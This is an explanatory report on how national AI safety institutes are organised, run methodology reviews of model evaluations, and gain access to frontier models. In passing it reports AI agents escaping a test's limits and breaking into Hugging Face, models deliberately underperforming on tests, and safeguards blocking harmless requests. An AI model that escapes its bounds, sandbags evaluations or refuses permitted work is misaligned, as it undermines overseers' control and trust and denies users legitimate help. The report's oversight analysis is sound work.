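# How National AI Safety Institutes Are Organised, and What Their Methodology Units Do

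## National AI safety institutes and the teams that check their methods

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and by late 2026 the institutes' international network had ten members, including the European Union. The British and American bodies have both since dropped the word "safety" from their names, but testing is still the core of their work. Some institutes also employ people to check whether a test measures what its designers think it measures, and how far its results should be trusted. A methodology unit is a separate team of these people that is not responsible for a risk area such as cyber attacks or biology.

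### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, with a rule for scoring the result. In a simple invented example from cyber security, testers set up an isolated computer that runs a small website with a known flaw. On it they hide a file containing a random string of characters, which only someone who has broken into the machine can read. The prompt gives the model the website's address and asks it to find a secret string somewhere on the server. The model works as an agent, meaning that it can take actions and see their results. It types commands, reads the output and tries again, up to a fixed number of steps. When it submits an answer, a short program scores it 1 if it matches the true string and 0 otherwise. The testers repeat the run, say ten times, because a model does not behave identically on every attempt, and seven matches give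 a success rate of 70%. They also keep the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, which can show whether it broke in by the intended route or found the string some other way.

Real test suites contain many such tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes more than 80 automated cyber evaluations in its 2025 *Our Research Agenda*, with tasks that rise in difficulty to roughly professional level. AISI also builds simulations in which an agent has to chain many steps into a whole attack. In spring 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of these simulations from start to end.

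Testers can rarely score a model just by matching its output to a fixed string. For AISI's first cyber study, in 2023, specialists from the security firm Trail of Bits broke an attack down into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and getting data out, and scored models on each task against the performance of experts. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, conceded that the findings rested on the experts' judgement and that nobody had measured how people did without a model's help. The study therefore gave little evidence of how much a model adds to what people can do alone. For written answers, testers often use an autograder, a language model that scores another model's output. In AISI's work on criminal misuse, for example, its staff and other government partners wrote questions seeking help with crimes (one asks how to embezzle from a company without the auditors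 noticing), reworded them many times, and ran them on a range of models. An autograder then sorted each reply into substantial help, unsubstantial help or refusal. This measures how readily models help, but not whether the help would work.

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the skill, or the testers may have prompted it badly or withheld a tool it needed. Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test does not understate the model's ability. AISI says in its agenda that quick automated tests often miss the most a model can do, so its cyber experts also probe models by hand. In its 2024 account, AISI lists such expert probing, or red-teaming, as one of four types of evaluation. The others are automated question sets, tests of agents, and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model to what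 they can do with existing tools such as web search.

### Why governments wanted their own tests

AI companies and a few independent research groups were already running tests of this kind in 2023. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, give two reasons why that was not enough. First, developers followed no standard approach to the quality or consistency of their tests. Second, some tests bear on national security, so only government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information may be able to run them. The second problem is harder to solve without a government body, since a company or university could in principle fix the first.

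*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) adds that the institutes probably have more bargaining power with companies than nonprofits do. A company that refuses a government access to its model may face stricter rules later, and a nonprofit can't make that threat. This is in slight tension with the paper's observation that the early institutes had no regulatory powers.

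At the start, AISI described its evaluations as an early warning system and a "secondary check". It said it would not designate any system as safe and that developers would still make the decisions about release.

### From a British taskforce to an international network

The institutes grew out of a British taskforce. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to focus on the most advanced models. In September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, using the field's term for the most capable models at a given time. In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where a number of countries and the leading AI companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit. Much of its purpose was pre-deployment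 evaluation, which means testing a model before its developer releases it. By its own count, the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, before or after release.

The United States announced its institute in the same month and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three institutes the first wave, and their October 2024 paper is still a useful description of what the founders intended. They found that all three were government bodies that concentrated on safety and left the rest of AI policy to other parts of government. The institutes were also technical, with researchers at the centre and as little bureaucracy as possible. The UK and US institutes had recruited well-known figures such as Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who had helped develop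 the main methods for training AI from human feedback and for supervising it.

The paper also sorts the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation. Research was mostly empirical work on what models can do and how to make them safer. Standards covered guidelines and protocols that shape what companies and agencies do. Cooperation connected governments, industry and researchers, at home and abroad. Evaluations were part of all three, since a test can produce research results, form the basis of a standard, and be run jointly by two governments.

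Of the three institutes, only the UK's had published significant work on concrete evaluations by the autumn of 2024. The US institute had detailed plans. Japan had said that its institute would do no research and development, and planned to use evaluations that others had built. Araujo and colleagues describe this as a pipeline with the UK and the US upstream and Japan downstream, and they expected the EU and Canada to be downstream as well.

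The paper is more cautious about the other bodies of the time. It treats the EU's AI Office as a separate kind because the office regulates the whole European market as well as testing models. Singapore had made an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, its safety institute. Canada had announced funding but little else. France's evaluation centre put more weight on innovation. The paper also records complaints that the institute model was too narrow, that it duplicated existing standards bodies, and that closeness to AI companies might compromise the institutes' impartiality.

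Some of this description is out of date. The AI Security Institute (AISI) took its present name on 14 February 2025. In July 2026 the UK government announced that AISI would move from the science and technology department to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models.

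The American institute has changed more. According to NIST, the Secretary of Commerce re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, abbreviated to CAISI in most of its publications. It became upstream in practice as well as in plans when it published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. In 2026 it took a third name, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks well outside the 2024 typology, such as assessing adversaries' AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST is taking comments on the centre's draft guide to uplift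 studies until February 2027.

The simplest list of who else is active is the membership of the international network, which governments set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and have since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (NAAIMES, 2026). Membership is weak evidence of testing capacity, because a government can send a delegation without having a laboratory. Germany is not listed as a separate member. It formally decided on 8 June 2026 to establish its own institute, and *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes "virtual beginnings" and a scope that is still unsettled.

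### A field without settled methods

All of these bodies took up a kind of testing that had few established rules. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* set out the problem early and clearly in January 2024, less than three months after the Bletchley summit. Apollo tests AI models and had built one of the demonstrations for the summit. It argued that people were about to rely on evaluations more than their quality justified. Companies were tying their safety policies to test results, and laws might do the same. If a result stops a company from releasing an expensive model, the company may well challenge it in court, and Apollo did not think the evaluations of the day would survive the scrutiny.

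Its main evidence was that scores moved for reasons unrelated to ability. One study it cites found that subtle changes in prompt formatting could shift the accuracy of widely used open models by up to 76 percentage points. That is the worst case, from 2023 models given prompts with a few worked examples, so it should not be read as a typical error. Anthropic had reported that relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could move a score by about five points. This shift is smaller but perhaps more worrying, because the changes that cause it are so trivial.

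Comparisons between models were fragile for the same reason. Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had set a record on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using a new way of combining the model's answers. When testers instead sampled 32 reasoned answers from each model and took the majority, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini Ultra. Days later Microsoft published another prompting technique that narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record. If a better prompt can turn up at any time, a safety test that finds a model cannot do something dangerous may only mean that testers have not yet found the right prompt.

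Apollo compared the field with aviation, which went from pioneers trying to stay in the air, through decades of informal norms, to formal standards backed by statistics after about 1960. It placed evaluations of dangerous capabilities near the beginning of that progression. Apollo essentially wanted testers to answer two questions: whether they are measuring the right quantity, which social scientists call construct validity, and how far anyone can trust the result. The second question includes whether the test covers enough varied cases, whether a second run gives the same answer, and whether the testers can attach a statistical confidence to the result. In the invented cyber task, seven successes in ten attempts is a 70% success rate, but with so few attempts a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%.

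Apollo had an interest in calling for more research on evaluations, since it does that research itself, and it described its post as a call for action, not an outline of a solution. But a month later AISI, which had little reason to exaggerate the problems of its own field, gave the same diagnosis, writing that safety testing had "virtually no established standards of best practice". Its research agenda the following year still listed as problems a lack of consensus about methods and language, immature measurement tools, and "haphazard data analysis", including the handling of uncertainty.

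### What a methodology unit does

A methodology unit is one answer to this problem. Three jobs define it.

The first is inventing methods that any team in the institute can use to score, sample, analyse or predict results. The AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) is one example. AISI's tests produce thousands of transcripts, far more than staff could comfortably read, so somebody has to work out how to check them in bulk. Another example is research on test-time compute, the amount of computation a model may use while it works on a task, and how much it affects scores.

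A methodology unit's second job is reviewing colleagues' work, and this most clearly separates it from an ordinary research group. Reviewers check whether the data from a planned or finished evaluation can support the claim. AISI's Science of Evaluations team, the best documented unit of this kind, aims to be "an independent voice" on the measurements of AISI and other organisations. Its independence within AISI is limited, because although the reviewers are not responsible for the cyber or biology results, they work for the same institute as the people who are.

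The third job is writing guidance, for colleagues or for the wider field. CAISI has written a good deal of it. NIST (2026) refers to its draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, and another NIST document, AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results.

Institutes can organise these jobs in different ways. AISI has a separate unit, Science of Evaluations. Its agenda lists this unit alongside an elicitation team and apart from the domain teams, which each build and run evaluations for one risk area. Reviewers in a separate unit have no stake in a particular result and can apply lessons from cyber testing to biology. But they are further from the subject matter, so a statistician may not notice that a hacking task is unrealistic.

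An institute can instead place its methodologists inside the domain teams. They then know the tasks well, but they check work that they helped to design, and each team may develop its own habits. CAISI may be closer to this arrangement, since its Applied Systems team writes about measurement science, but that is thin evidence. AISI, in London, does not strictly separate methodology from domain work either. Its Autonomous Systems team devised its own way of splitting a broad ability, such as a model copying itself across the internet, into smaller abilities, and built 50 tasks to cover them.

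Finally, an institute may have no methodology staff and take its methods from others, as Japan planned to do in 2024. For a small institute, this costs little and may well be sensible. But it still needs someone who can do the methodological work of judging whether a borrowed test suits the model, the language and the risk at hand.

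## Legal form, mandate and distance from regulators

An institute's place in government limits what even a careful methodology unit can achieve. It determines who can give the testers orders or stop them from publishing, and whether the testers could later fine a company that showed them an unreleased model. Most governments founded their institutes quickly, by executive decision rather than a dedicated law, and their arrangements are quite different.

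### Six ways to house an institute

| Institute | Legal form | What this makes easy | What this makes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (AISI) | Directorate of a ministry, since July 2026 the Cabinet Office | Reaching ministers, handling secret information | Keeping a distance from the government of the day |
| US (CAISI) | Centre inside NIST, the standards agency | Turning test methods into public guidance | Resisting political changes to its leadership and tasks |
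| EU (AI Office) | Part of the European Commission, with enforcement powers | Obtaining documents and models by law | Informal exchange with companies it may later fine |
| Japan | Coordinating body with a host agency | Agreeing on one approach across ministries | Building a large laboratory of its own |
| Singapore | Research centre at a university | Scientific work and publication | Any authority over companies |
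| Germany | Virtual body drawn from two existing agencies | Starting within weeks | Keeping a distance from regulators |

A directorate like AISI has no legal existence apart from its ministry, so a government can create, rename or move it without an act of Parliament. The British government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office in this way. At the end of November 2026, the web page announcing de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still listed AISI under the old science department.

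The form also puts testers very close to politicians. Until the end of September 2026, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's findings could therefore reach the Prime Minister easily, but the same person helped to produce the evidence and advised on how to respond to it. She has since become AISI's vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which reduces the overlap but does not end it.

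As a directorate, AISI answers to its minister, so members of Parliament who want to question its methods mostly depend on the minister's goodwill and their own persistence. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, though one slow reply doesn't prove much.

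The American centre is part of NIST, an agency whose usual work is measurement and voluntary standards. NIST routinely publishes drafts for comment, which suits methodological guidance well. The weakness of this arrangement is that NIST belongs to the Commerce Department and the centre has no statute of its own.

The EU's AI Office is the only one of the six bodies that can compel companies. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission, acting through the Office, can evaluate a general-purpose model, require its provider to hand over documents, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluation by the Office may therefore become evidence in a legal case, and the company can challenge its methods in court. Apollo Research's worry that the tests of early 2024 would not survive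 such a challenge applies most directly to the Office.

Japan's institute has its secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry, and several ministries help steer the institute. This arrangement suits a body whose main job was to bring together others' work. Singapore's institute, the Digital Trust Centre, belongs to Nanyang Technological University. A university is well suited to hiring researchers and publishing methods, but companies have no particular reason to fear it, and classified work is probably harder to do there.

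### Germany's unfinished choice

Germany has yet to choose a permanent legal form for its institute, so the arguments about each option are unusually easy to see. The National Security Council decided in June to set up the institute. This followed from a commitment Germany made in Seoul in 2024. Pralle and colleagues write that the institute began as a "nucleus" drawing on the existing capacities of two government agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the cybersecurity authority, covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks among other things, covers safety. A spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly said in early August that the nucleus was already working, before the formal announcement on 31 August.

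The main advantage of a virtual body is that it can start quickly. It needs no building or separate budget at first, and it can use the agencies' existing staff. It can also begin talks with foreign partners. The German nucleus was already talking to its French and British counterparts and to the AI Office by August.

The institute's scope is less clear. The council's decision seems to deal mainly with the cyber risks of advanced models, but the digital ministry has announced a second phase with more subjects and more capacity. The institute is also meant to assess the opportunities of AI and to pass security findings to business and civil society. Other proposals in the German debate include regular risk assessments for the whole federal government and systematic tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for loss of control over AI systems. Together, these tasks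 would be a lot for an institute that is starting small. Assessing opportunities may also bring some pressure to promote the technology, which would conflict with testing it.

There is more agreement that the institute should not be a regulator. The federal government wants a purely non-regulatory body and leaves enforcement to the AI Office and the German market surveillance authorities. Interest groups go further, arguing that the institute should be clearly distinct from regulators such as the BSI and BNetzA because developers will otherwise be reluctant to cooperate on the basis of trust. But the institute's nucleus consists of people from those two agencies. The BSI has replied that the institute will not carry out regulatory or market surveillance work. Developers would also want to know whether an official who learns of a flaw through the institute may use that knowledge back at the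 BSI.

Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of a permanent institute set up as a GmbH, a German limited company, owned by the federal government. They link this to financial flexibility and pay, since ordinary public pay scales make it hard to hire AI researchers.

A company also has its own legal personality, so it can sign confidentiality agreements with developers, hire staff and buy computing time in its own name. The government can found one without legislation, while a new independent federal authority needs an act of parliament. A company cannot issue orders or fines unless a statute empowers it to, which makes a promise not to regulate developers more credible.

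The owner of a GmbH can give its managing directors binding instructions, so the form distances an institute from a ministry's daily routine but does not by itself protect a finding that the minister dislikes. Parliament also scrutinises a GmbH less directly than an authority. Germany's experience with SPRIND, its federal agency for breakthrough innovation, suggests that the form does not automatically bring flexibility. SPRIND has been a GmbH since 2019, but the Bundestag still had to pass a special law in 2023 to relax the budget and pay rules that came with its public money. An institute in the same form would probably need similar exemptions, and if parliament has to legislate for them, it could also protect the institute's right to publish.

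### Should the tester also regulate?

People often confuse the question of whether anyone should have the power to stop a dangerous model with the question of whether the testers should hold that power. Someone can consistently want binding rules and want the testers to have no part in enforcing them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, for example, treats a narrow law on AI safety as a first step, but recommends that AISI become an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers and stay out of regulation.

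The case for separating testers from regulators is that companies are likely to share more with testers who cannot penalise them. Besides the public version of a model, testers want an early version, perhaps with its safeguards removed, and a candid account of what went wrong in the company's own tests. Engineers are more likely to give that account to fellow researchers than to officials who could open a case against their employer, and if the tester can impose fines, the company's lawyers will want to read everything first.

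Separation from regulators also affects the quality of the science. A research body can publish a tentative result with a wide margin of error and correct it a month later, but a regulator that does this risks an appeal. The regulator therefore has some reason to prefer tests that are easy to defend over tests that are informative, and in a young field these may differ considerably.

However, the evidence that developers share more with a body that cannot punish them is fairly thin. The German interest groups and the Tony Blair Institute argue that they do, but have not measured it. The British record is mixed. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was worried before the 2024 election by reports that AISI had been unable to test some models before release. In 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK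 PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. AISI could not have punished anyone on either occasion, so lacking that power clearly does not guarantee a tester access, though it may help.

Araujo and colleagues argued that a voluntary tester's bargaining power comes from the threat of stricter rules. If they are right, the cooperation AISI receives depends partly on the prospect that another body will regulate. A tester without powers of its own probably works best when a regulator also exists, so the argument for keeping the two separate also supports having both.

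Other industries combine testing and standard-setting in one body. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety in the United States, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. The analogy is imperfect because a car regulator can buy a car from a dealer without the manufacturer's cooperation, whereas an AI tester who wants to see a model before release needs either the company's agreement or a law that compels the company to provide it.

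The main objection to a tester separate from regulators is that nobody has to act on its findings. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds raised this objection in a Commons debate in May 2026, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. She said AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Her example doesn't show whether the failure lay in AISI's lack of powers or in its choice of what to test for, and new powers would have fixed only the first problem.

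British ministers long treated the division of labour between AISI and regulators as settled. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build evidence and inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This approach also had support from the opposition. In June the Conservative peer Mark Harper praised AISI in the Lords and said that he did not want a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He preferred existing regulators to apply common principles and weigh them against growth.

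That position came under pressure after OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (2026), asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised a system in which many regulators each deal with some harms and no single body coordinates them. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) describes the committee's proposal as a new oversight body "with teeth". The committee was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, which are fairly distant from AISI's usual work. Narayan (2026) wrote in a letter to another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping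 "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the most detailed account of what a tester without powers cannot do. The committee praises AISI but states that it "is not a regulator". It says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own. The last of these is the most awkward for AISI, because a company can disagree with even a technically excellent evaluation.

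The committee identifies ten gaps in British arrangements. Closing several of them would directly change a tester's position. There is no statutory power to obtain a model, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, no duty to report incidents, and no power to halt a release. The committee also wants controls on companies' internal use of models before release, which a system built around pre-deployment tests can easily miss. Other gaps concern liability and protection for whistleblowers.

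The committee says that AISI's voluntary cooperation and access to talent must be protected. A government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable, informed by research institutions. This suggests a regulator separate from AISI, with AISI supplying the evidence.

A government that separates AISI from the regulator would need a rule for what information AISI shares. Developers will treat the two as one body if AISI passes on everything it learns, which removes the benefit of separation, but a regulator that receives nothing has to repeat the tests or act without the results. The government could let AISI keep informal disclosures confidential while requiring it to report results above a published danger threshold. Much would then depend on the threshold and the statistics behind it, because a small change in a measured score could trigger legal consequences.

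AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026, and the letter appeared on the government's website the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Andy Burnham read two passages from it to a parliamentary committee, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems.

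These passages are about the pace of AI and the weakness of safeguards, not AISI's own mandate. But the episode illustrates how a body without powers can have influence. Burnham had the letter for about a day before he quoted it in public and proposed four principles for international discussion. One was independent verification by experts, possibly working inside the companies, who would check whether developers manage risks effectively. He did not tell the committee whether AISI would supply these experts or what would happen if they found a problem. He called the principles the start of a conversation, and they do not amount to a decision to legislate.

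### The American centre's record

A law can protect an institute by fixing its tasks, giving its director a term of office and requiring it to publish. CAISI has no statute of its own, so in 2025 the Secretary of Commerce was able to change its name and purpose on his own authority.

According to ABC News, the centre got a new director in April 2026 who lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Arvind Raman then became acting head while remaining director of NIST.

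Control was moving towards the White House in the same months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that in about April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology office head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

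The centre also suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still issues guidance on how to run tests, but without the results, outsiders cannot check whether the centre follows its own advice.

It is hard to judge how much of this amounts to political interference, because the accounts of who gives the orders come from unnamed officials and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is small, at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

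The latest change of name is weaker evidence of interference than it might seem, because President Trump ordered agencies across the government to call AI "super intelligence", and a centre with "AI" in its name was an obvious candidate for renaming. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA hurrying to change its documents and computer systems. The loss of the centre's directors and the end of its public reports matter much more.

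AISI has no statute either, and it has kept publishing results while moving closer to the Prime Minister. So a testing body can work well without a statute as long as the government supports it. The American record shows that a body's situation can change quickly, with few formal obstacles, when that support becomes uncertain.

### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a federal process for judging the cyber abilities of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process works and proposes changes to it.

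A small group of national security agencies builds classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and sets a classified threshold. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term that the order does not define publicly. The government then asks developers, who take part voluntarily, to give it access to the model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners". These partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure, get the model before the public does, presumably so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

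The federation objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. If the tests measure the wrong ability, or the threshold is in the wrong place, no outsider with the right expertise can notice. A methodology unit exists to solve a similar problem inside an institute, but secrecy makes the problem worse. A colleague in another team can at least read an ordinary evaluation and object to it.

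Publishing a test of offensive cyber skills could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The federation therefore accepts the secrecy and suggests that the Department of Defense appoint assessors who can work under the same security restrictions. It proposes federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements. Examples include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services, where outside assessors first examine the product.

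The proposal would add time and cost, which the federation considers manageable. A larger weakness is that the NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so an assessor that the department appoints and pays would be independent of OpenAI or Google but not fully independent of the agency whose standard it was checking. Such an assessor would still be better than no second assessor.

The federation also complains that the order contains no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It wants NIST to publish criteria, in consultation with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency. That would give NIST a public role in a process that is otherwise mostly secret. The request is fairly modest, because criteria for choosing companies would not reveal how the classified tests work.

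### Three proposals in Congress

Legislation would last longer than an executive order, which a later president can revoke. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups sent the leaders of the Senate a list of minimum demands. They wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards, and independent audits of AI models to be mandatory. They also asked Congress to leave the states free to go further.

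By early December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Because CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, the proposals would bring testing and enforcement much closer together than the British committee seems to want.

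The bills differ in how much they would demand of companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model, but it contains no binding federal safety standards and so falls short of the coalition's first demand. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Under such a system, a wrong test result could keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through, so the quality of evaluations would matter far more than when a government only gives advice.

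The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This could solve much of the access problem, though evaluators who spend years alongside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and by then companies would probably have replaced the models that prompted these measures several times.

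## Access to models, staff and computing

To test a frontier model, an institute needs access to it, staff who know how to test it, and enough computing power. A shortage of any of these restricts the methods it can use. For example, testers who have a model for a week can't run a month-long study, and an institute with statisticians but no engineers can't run long agent tests.

### What access includes

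AISI gets its models through voluntary agreements. It has secured access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of DSIT (2026), the science department that housed it until July. The British and American institutes also agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share model access and exchange experts. AISI lists joint pre-deployment evaluations from later that year of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

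At a minimum, testers get access to the same product as any paying customer. A better agreement gives them an early version, so they can start testing before release. The developer may keep training the model in the meantime, so the results may not hold for the released version. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should reassess a model whenever its developer deploys an update.

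Testers also want a version with weaker safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do and an attacker may later find a way around them. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards still block some harmless requests. A tester who has only Fable and sees it fail a hacking task may therefore have measured the safeguards rather than the model's skill.

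Current models usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary of them. Access to the full reasoning can help testers tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill, misunderstood the task or deliberately underperformed.

Finally, testers need time. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 to assess how well it could do AI research and development (METR 2026). METR could see the model's reasoning but ran only a small number of tests. It relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR received no payment. It drafted the summary of the assessment, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

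This is a sensible use of ten days, since a few fresh tests can show whether a company's figures are plausible. But METR mostly checked Anthropic's account rather than measuring separately, so if Anthropic had run its benchmarks badly, METR could easily have carried the error into its own conclusion.

### Who can demand a model

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. The Office may demand access when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline, and the company risks a fine if it refuses. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since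 August 2026.

Most of the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, so the power is better suited to examining a model already on sale than one still in training. It also suits a formal investigation better than routine testing, because the Office has to justify each request.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI would need legislation to get such a power. The American federal process under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary. Some American states have begun to require outside checks, but by private bodies. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. California's law of September 2026 lets organisations become officially designated verifiers but does not require developers to use them.

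Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers largely decide what testers assess and what they may publish when access depends on the developers' goodwill. They cite reports of developers restricting information and demanding "razor-thin" turnaround times. The paper's lead authors work for organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they have an interest in stronger rights for evaluators. However, METR's ten days are consistent with the reports of short turnaround times.

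In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges similar to employees'. This could give evaluators much deeper access than two weeks of using a model through an interface. Kalkar and colleagues write that tensions over publishing findings have already appeared.

### The dispute of September 2026

According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to the first Mythos and Fable models before release. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

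AISI did not have access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) called this the first time that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic announced that it was limiting the model to a set of American organisations and working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

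Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later, Politico revealed that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

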